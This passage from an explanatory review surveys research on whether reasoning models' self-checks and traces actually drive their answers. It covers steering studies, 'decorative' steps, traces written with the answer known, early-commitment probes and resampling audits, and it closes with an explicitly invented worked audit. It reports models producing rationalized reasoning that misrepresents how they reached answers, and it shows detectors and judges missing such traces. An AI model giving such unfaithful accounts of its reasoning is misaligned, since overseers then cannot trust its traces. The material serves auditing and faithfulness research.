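$$v = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_q \left[\bar h_{\text{recovered}}(q) - \bar h_{\text{clean}}(q)\right].$$

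The tokens whose probability this vector would raise most included "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and Chinese words for "but actually". That fits an error signal, but it would also fit a model writing an answer that contradicts the text before it, however it reached that answer.

Steering gives better evidence. The group asked models to find the wrong step in written solutions. Adding the vector raised their success on flawed solutions to competition problems by about 5 points, and subtracting it lowered their success. In some cases, adding the vector also made models reject more correct solutions, so part of the gain came from flagging errors more often in general. On GSM8K problems with a planted error, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent.

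### Why steering helped in one study and not the other

Yuan and colleagues' steering added at most 4 points, but they were trying to fix the models' own errors. Steering can't supply a method that a model hasn't learned. Phan and colleagues' main tests used planted errors, which models could usually correct once they recalculated. In those cases, making a model more likely to contradict its trace is enough.

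The directions also came from different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues used the weights of a probe that separated right traces from wrong ones across many problems. Subtracting such a direction may remove a sign of failure without changing its cause. Phan and colleagues' vector came from moments when models wrote answers that contradicted their thinking, so it is more closely tied to a behaviour that steering can strengthen. They also steered reasoning models, which already tended to reconsider, while Yuan and colleagues steered ordinary Qwen2.5 models.

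On ordinary problems, the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because neither shows that steering can reliably repair a model's own mistakes. Phan and colleagues tried the critique vector on four tests without planted errors and report consistent gains, but of the 16 results they list, 7 rose, 7 stayed the same and 2 fell. The largest increase, 6.6 points, was two extra problems out of 30. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B rose from 57.7 to 62.9 percent, but it had scored 96 percent in the group's earlier test, so the two tests must have been run under very different conditions.

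### Does a self-check affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much each step of a trace affects the answer. They start with the answer $y^*$ that the model gives after its full trace. For a step $s$ with earlier steps $C$, they make altered versions, $s'$ and $C'$, by slightly changing the numbers. They then cut the trace off after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability of $y^*$. The true-thinking score is

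$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is intact. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong.

The last check in the shop trace applies the discount and tax to 75 dollars and gets 66. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the model gives 75 a probability of 98 percent after the real check and 96 percent after an altered one when the earlier steps are intact. When the earlier numbers are altered, the probability is 60 percent after the real check and 10 percent after the altered one. The score is the average of the two differences, $(0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26$. A check that had almost no effect on these probabilities would score close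 to zero.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

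A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored a step. The model might detect an altered number and recalculate it, as Phan and colleagues' models did with planted errors. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the alteration changes a 1 to a 4 at the start of an otherwise familiar identity, so the model can infer the original number and give the same answer. The score also measures only the effect on an immediate answer, so it doesn't capture a doubt that mainly starts another line of reasoning.

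The score is more useful for spotting checks that the model fails to act on. In these cases, the earlier numbers are wrong and the check is right, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

#### Making a model use its own check

To see whether they could change this, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activity at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps, then steered models along the resulting direction. Steering at the most effective layer recovered the right answer in up to about 51 percent of cases where a model had failed to follow a correct self-check. So the models could often use the information in their checks, even though they hadn't done so without steering.

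The same steering also makes models follow wrong steps. The group took cases in which a distilled R1 model had reached the right answer despite an altered step, and steered it to use that step. On one competition set, this made its answer wrong in 55 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent when they steered in a random direction. The direction therefore controls how much the model relies on a step, not its ability to judge whether the step is right.

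Steering models to disregard a step gave less clear results. For one model on AIME problems, this steering corrected 91.2 percent of the answers that an altered step had made wrong, but steering in a random direction corrected 76.5 percent. Disturbing the step in almost any way may be enough to stop the model from following it.

### What sets off a "wait"

The causal standard requires that a model write "wait" because it internally detected a problem. Several studies find that reflection is at least associated with uncertainty. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 pairs of consecutive steps from a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters. The model's uncertainty about the next token averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps. The two ranges overlap heavily, and harder problems could increase both uncertainty and reflection.

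They also found a direction that separates reflective steps from others. A model's activity along it predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.85 for one distilled model and 0.77 for another, but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. Steering along it changed how much the models reflected, with small effects on accuracy. On GSM8K, reducing reflection cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 32 percent and its accuracy by 0.14 points. On the harder MATH-500, a similar cut in tokens lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.84 points. Increasing reflection never raised accuracy by as much as 1 point.

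*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a causal link. It reports that steering a model along a direction associated with its confidence changed the probability that it would write a backtracking word after proposing an answer. At least some uses of "wait" therefore depend on an internal state and not only on the habit of writing the word at that point.

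#### Directions that base models already have

Some of this machinery exists before a model learns to write long traces. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), researchers ran the same traces through a base model and a reasoning model made from it. They derived steering directions from each model's activity shortly before the trace backtracked. Because that activity comes before the backtracking word, the directions can't just reflect the word itself.

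Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey this and related work in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They conclude that base models already have directions for backtracking, and that later training mainly teaches models when to use the abilities they have. This would explain how training on a few thousand traces, or adding a single "Wait", can shrink models' blind spot for their own errors.

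It is also relevant to staged corrections. If students mainly need to learn when to use an existing ability, the timing of each correction matters most, and a writer with the answer key uses it to decide that timing.

However, a direction in a base model doesn't prove that the model can already correct itself. People often change their minds in text, and a model needs some internal signal of an approaching change of mind just to predict it. Distillation may also create new mechanisms. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which imitation training produced many new attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) that contributed to reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

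### Students trained with and without the answer

No published study appears to compare the faithfulness of students trained on hindsight-written traces with that of students trained on answer-blind ones. Lee and colleagues found in a matched experiment that students learn to state an answer early. They measured accuracy and the position of the answer, but not whether the rest of the trace affected the answer.

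The closest comparison is in *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict the outcomes of criminal cases in China. The teacher model saw both the facts and the court's judgment. With an unrestricted prompt, it tended to explain backwards from the judgment, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that required it to reason forward from the facts. They trained one student model on each kind of explanation, then gave both the same reinforcement learning.

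To test the students, legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury. The student trained on forward explanations changed its prediction in the legally expected direction 83 percent of the time, and the one trained on backward explanations did so 60 percent of the time. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the instruction matters more than seeing the answer. But both teachers saw the judgment, so the experiment doesn't test traces written without the answer. It also can't show whether predictions depend on the written reasoning, because a student could ignore its own explanation and respond correctly to the changed fact by reading it from the case.

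Other studies cover parts of the question. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the right answer in a teacher's prompt with a wrong one. Teachers given the wrong answer reached that answer four to five times as often as a teacher given no answer. This shows that a supplied answer can strongly influence what a teacher writes, but the test wasn't run on students. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) does test students, but it counts reasoning as faithful if another model judges that it supports the student's answer, so a well-written rationalization would pass.

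*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that, after distillation, a small Llama student attended to more of the sentences in a trace that its teacher attended to. This suggests that students can inherit some of the way a teacher uses a trace, as well as its wording. If so, it matters whether any sentences in the teacher's traces influenced its answers.

Training can make reasoning more or less faithful. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make their reasoning less faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that discourages shortcuts from the prompt straight to the answer. This training made models rely more on their traces and mention shortcuts more openly.

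Researchers could test this directly with Lee and colleagues' two groups of students by altering a number late in each student's trace and measuring how often the final answer changes. If training on hindsight-written traces teaches students to settle on an answer before writing the trace, those students' answers should change less often. The comparison would have to use problems that both groups solve, since a student may also keep its answer because it detects the error.

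## How can rationalized traces and empty corrections be detected?

Auditors need separate tests for whether the writer of a training trace had the answer and whether a trained model's corrections do anything, because answering one question doesn't settle the other. Kang and colleagues' student models trained on real corrections, written without access to the answers, and got no better at correcting themselves. A model trained on staged corrections may still have learned from its other data how to check its work.

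### Auditing the training data

A trace written towards a known answer almost always ends in that answer, so passing a correctness filter doesn't show that a trace was written without it. The filter can even raise the share of such traces. In the self-distillation study by Kim, Luo and colleagues, a model solved 30 percent of a set of problems unaided and 98 percent with a full solution in its prompt. If a developer mixed equal numbers of both kinds of attempt and kept only the correct ones, 98/(98 + 30), or 77 percent, would be solution-guided.

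A right answer is also weak evidence that the steps are right. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model and a distilled one on 784 medical questions that both answered correctly, so a filter on final answers would have kept all their traces. With uncertain cases excluded, 22.1 percent of the base model's steps and 37.5 percent of the distilled model's contained errors.

#### Reading the text

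A simple detector searches for phrases that reveal the writer was given the answer, such as "the given answer is 75". But data makers often tell the writer to avoid such phrases. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) includes a prompt for repairing a student's wrong draft. The prompt supplies the correct answer as "a checking hint" and tells the writer not to mention a supplied answer, the draft or the instructions. If the writer obeys, a word search will find nothing, even though the answer may have determined which steps the writer replaced.

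*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether subtler signs remain. The researchers had seven open models solve mathematics problems unaided, and also gave them the correct answers and asked for convincing reasoning leading to them. They discarded incorrect unaided solutions, then tried to distinguish the two kinds of trace using style, a text classifier, and a probe of the model's internal activity as it processed the finished trace.

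They tested a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, on different material, taken from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for which experts labeled over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The last column of the table below estimates how many traces each detector would wrongly flag if it were set to catch 80 percent of the traces it should flag. The estimate assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

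| Detector | Traces | AUROC | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | Known prompts, seven models | 0.47–0.67 | 59–83% |
| Text classifier | Known prompts, two models | 0.50 and 0.56 | 80% and 73% |
| Activity probe | Known prompts, seven models | 0.56–0.81 | 35–74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Expert labels, right answers | 0.83 | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Expert labels, wrong answers | 0.68 | 57% |

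The text classifier did little better than guessing. The probe did better, but two of its three lowest scores came from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write the long traces that developers most want to audit.

The judge's 0.83 is the relevant figure for a filtered dataset, where every answer is right. But the experts labelled only 107 of the 789 right-answer traces as rationalized. At the estimated rates, the judge would catch about 86 of these and wrongly flag about 209 others, so roughly seven in ten flags would be mistaken. The score also measures agreement with experts who couldn't see how the model had reached its answer, not how well a judge recognizes traces whose writer is known to have had the answer.

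Stronger judges don't give an obvious cutoff either. Peng and colleagues had two models rate how self-contained 500 traces were. Claude Opus 4.6 gave traces from the neutral prompt an average of 4.38, and GPT-5.4 gave them 3.58. Claude rated traces from the prompt that said to hide the answer as slightly more answer-driven than the neutral ones, while GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less so. All the traces were written with the response in view, so the ratings don't show how often the judges would be wrong when telling them apart from traces written without it.

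Judges are better at finding broken steps. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three judges flagged 83 to 95 percent of deliberately altered steps, but also 10 to 30 percent of correct ones. When they read whole traces, they reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of the traces that had none. Even a perfect judge of steps would pass the staged shop trace, because its check is sound.

#### Position and entropy

The early-answer rate is a weak detector on single traces, with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.56. Checking a fixed window works better. Lee and colleagues report that the answer appeared in the first 1,000 characters of 42.0 percent of the hindsight-written traces and 12.2 percent of the answer-blind ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.96. This test still misses more than half of the hindsight-written traces, and a writer can evade either test by delaying the answer.

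Some problems also tend to produce early answers whether or not the writer already knows the answer. When the hindsight-written trace gave its answer early, the answer-blind trace of the same problem did too in 48.9 percent of cases, compared with 6.0 percent for the other problems. Comparing two traces of the same problem controls for this difference between problems, and the hindsight-written trace reached its answer after fewer characters in 75 percent of pairs.

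A model's entropy, or uncertainty, can reveal that a trace depends on the answer even when the text doesn't show it. Peng and colleagues combined their probabilistic measure with trajectory anchoring, the drop in a model's uncertainty when it can see the answer, and set a threshold of 50 on each scale. Of the traces, 38.0 percent from the neutral prompt and 54.8 percent from the skeleton-first prompt fell below both thresholds. An auditor using these thresholds would pass those traces, although all of them were written with the answer available. The test also requires a model similar to the one that wrote the trace, since another model may be uncertain at different points.

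#### Keeping records

A developer who keeps a provenance record for each trace doesn't have to infer the writer's prompt from the text. The record can include the full prompt, the model and its version, the number of rejected attempts and any later edits. For the repairs in *Beyond the Answer*, it would include the answer that the writer was given but had to leave out. It would also include the instruction, which mattered more than the visible answer in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

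Records don't show how much the writer used the answer. They also don't show whether the writer was itself trained on traces written with the answer known, unless its developer kept records too. And a buyer has to trust that the seller's records are complete.

### Auditing the trained model

#### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it reasons, its reasoning may be a justification of that answer. In a January 2025 LessWrong post, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Kyle Cox looked for this early commitment. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extended the work to five models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

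They recorded each model's activity at the last token before its reasoning. From training examples they calculated the direction

$$w = \bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}},$$

the difference between the average activity before traces that ended in "yes" and before those that ended in "no". On new questions, they predicted the answer from how closely the activity pointed in this direction. The AUROC was above 0.9 for almost every model on three of the tasks. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

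Steering along the direction often reversed the answer. The model sometimes invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and sometimes gave true premises followed by a conclusion that contradicted them. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly affected the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. In the one reasoning model tested, the answer could be predicted with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

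A model that commits to an answer early may still check it later. On questions about anachronisms, the probes predicted answers almost perfectly, yet replacing the reasoning with a misleading version overturned more than half of the sampled right answers in every model. Similarly, a student might lean towards 75 dollars before writing anything, then abandon it if the discount and tax don't give 66. A probe could detect that initial leaning, but not how the student would respond to a mismatch. Early commitment also isn't always a fault. According to Cox's post, a model that knows the right answer and then makes a mistake in its reasoning should probably disregard the mistake.

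*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that models from three families record a belief about each option as they read it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. Probes applied before any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. In cases where the model chose the hinted option, these early probes matched GPT-5-nano, which had read the entire trace, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

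However, recovering an answer from a model's activity doesn't show that the model has committed to it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could also recover the hinted option when the model had rejected the hint. In Qwen3-8B, recovery on one test was 99 percent accurate at the start of the trace, fell to near chance in the middle and rose to 95 percent near the end. An auditor who checked only the middle of the trace would have missed the hinted option.

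#### Continuing from the middle

In mid-trace resampling, an auditor cuts a trace at a given point, has the model write many continuations, and calculates the share that reach the right answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) does this at ten points in Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at competition problems, with 16 continuations from each point. In the traces the paper presents, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but at some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) keeps the first three-quarters of a trace and regenerates the rest. Correct traces often led to the same answer again, while wrong ones typically continued with similar faulty reasoning.

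A low success rate after an error shows that the model seldom recovers, but a high rate doesn't show that it noticed the error. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by only 3.7 to 11.4 percent, but the models may have either found the error or solved the problem again. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) expresses recovery as a share of the model's success without the error. This accounts for the problem's difficulty but doesn't show which of the two the model did.

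Resampling can also test whether a particular "wait" affects what follows. The auditor compares continuations that include the doubt with ones in which the model wrote something else at that point. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to measure how a sentence affects the answer and later sentences. Since a model may raise the same doubt a few lines later, *Thought Branches* (2025) also counts how many resamples it takes to remove a sentence's content altogether. It found that text inserted from outside had smaller and less stable effects than text the model had written itself.

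The same study found that an unmentioned hint can influence a trace gradually, over many sentences, so removing one sentence may reveal little. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the amount of computation is another limitation. Sampling 16 continuations from each of ten points in 200 traces requires 32,000 continuations.

Deleting steps takes less compute but can give misleading results. For correct answers in *FaithCoT-Bench*, a faithfulness score based on how much the answer depends on each step tended to be higher for rationalized traces than for genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.33. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model able to solve the problem works out the missing step again. The true thinking score, which alters steps instead of deleting them, has a similar problem.

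### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 50,000 mathematics traces and no records of how they were written. An auditor picks 1,000 of the problems and has the model suspected of writing the traces solve them without the answers. It solves 800, and these solutions are the answer-blind twins of the corpus traces. In 74 percent of the pairs, the answer appears earlier in the corpus trace than in its twin. If the same model had written both without the answer, the figure should be about 50 percent, so the writer probably had the answers to many of these problems. The 200 problems without twins remain untested, and they are the ones on which a writer was most likely to need the answer.

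The auditor then trains two copies of a small model, one on the 800 corpus traces and one on their twins. Each student attempts new problems several times, and the auditor selects 200 that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so that recovery is possible. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) selects problems in a similar way.

For each problem, the auditor cuts off a wrong attempt just after its first wrong step and a right attempt at about the same point. The student continues both and also makes a fresh attempt with the same token allowance. A judge that doesn't know which prefix contains the error records whether the student soon rejects the prefix's last step.

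| Result, out of 200 | Twin-trained student | Corpus-trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the last step when it is wrong | 96 | 130 |
| Rejects the last step when it is right | 24 | 118 |
| Right answer from a wrong prefix | 84 | 26 |
| Right answer from a right prefix | 184 | 178 |
| Right answer from a fresh attempt | 80 | 76 |

The corpus-trained student's corrections are empty. It objects more often than the other student, but it objects to right steps almost as often as to wrong ones, and the 6-point difference could be due to chance. It succeeds 13 percent of the time when it continues from its own wrong prefixes, compared with 38 percent when it starts over. After objecting to a right step, it usually returns to the right answer, so those objections change little.

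The twin-trained student detects errors, since it rejects four times as many wrong steps as right ones. Of its 84 recoveries, 70 came from the 96 continuations that rejected the wrong step, a success rate of 73 percent. Fresh attempts at the same 96 problems succeed 45 percent of the time. The total number of recoveries wouldn't have shown that the student detects errors, because fresh attempts do about as well overall.

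The auditor resamples from just before each rejection and keeps only the continuations that don't contain one. If the rejections cause the recoveries, the success rate should fall. The auditor also resamples the wrong step until the student writes it correctly. If the rejections were responses to the error, most of them should then disappear.

By contrast, a student that merely re-solves problems might reject 30 wrong steps and 28 right ones, yet reach the right answer from about 80 of the wrong prefixes, the same as when starting fresh. If it ignored its earlier work entirely, its success from right prefixes would also fall to about 80.

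A difference between one pair of students isn't enough to blame the corpus, because small students vary widely between training runs. The auditor should repeat the training with several seeds. The students' errors also differ, so one may look worse at detection because its remaining mistakes are harder to see. Comparing the students on problems that both sometimes fail reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

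| Test | Used on | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness filter | Data | The final answer is right | How the writer reached it |
| Word search or text classifier | Data | Open references to a supplied answer | Traces that hide them |
| Model judge | Data | Broken or unsupported steps | Sound rationalizations; it also flags many good traces |
| Answer position | Data | Answers stated before the working | Answers held back until the end |
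| Entropy with and without the answer | Data | How far the answer narrows the choice of words | Choices that change while uncertainty stays the same |
| Provenance record | Data | What the writer had and what it was told to do | How much it used the answer |
| Probe before the reasoning | Model | An early lean towards an answer | Whether a later check could overturn it |
| Mid-trace resampling | Model | Where the model stops recovering | Whether it detected the error or re-solved the problem |
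| Wrong and right prefixes, with fresh attempts | Model | Whether objections follow errors and beat starting over | Which internal signal, if any, sets them off |
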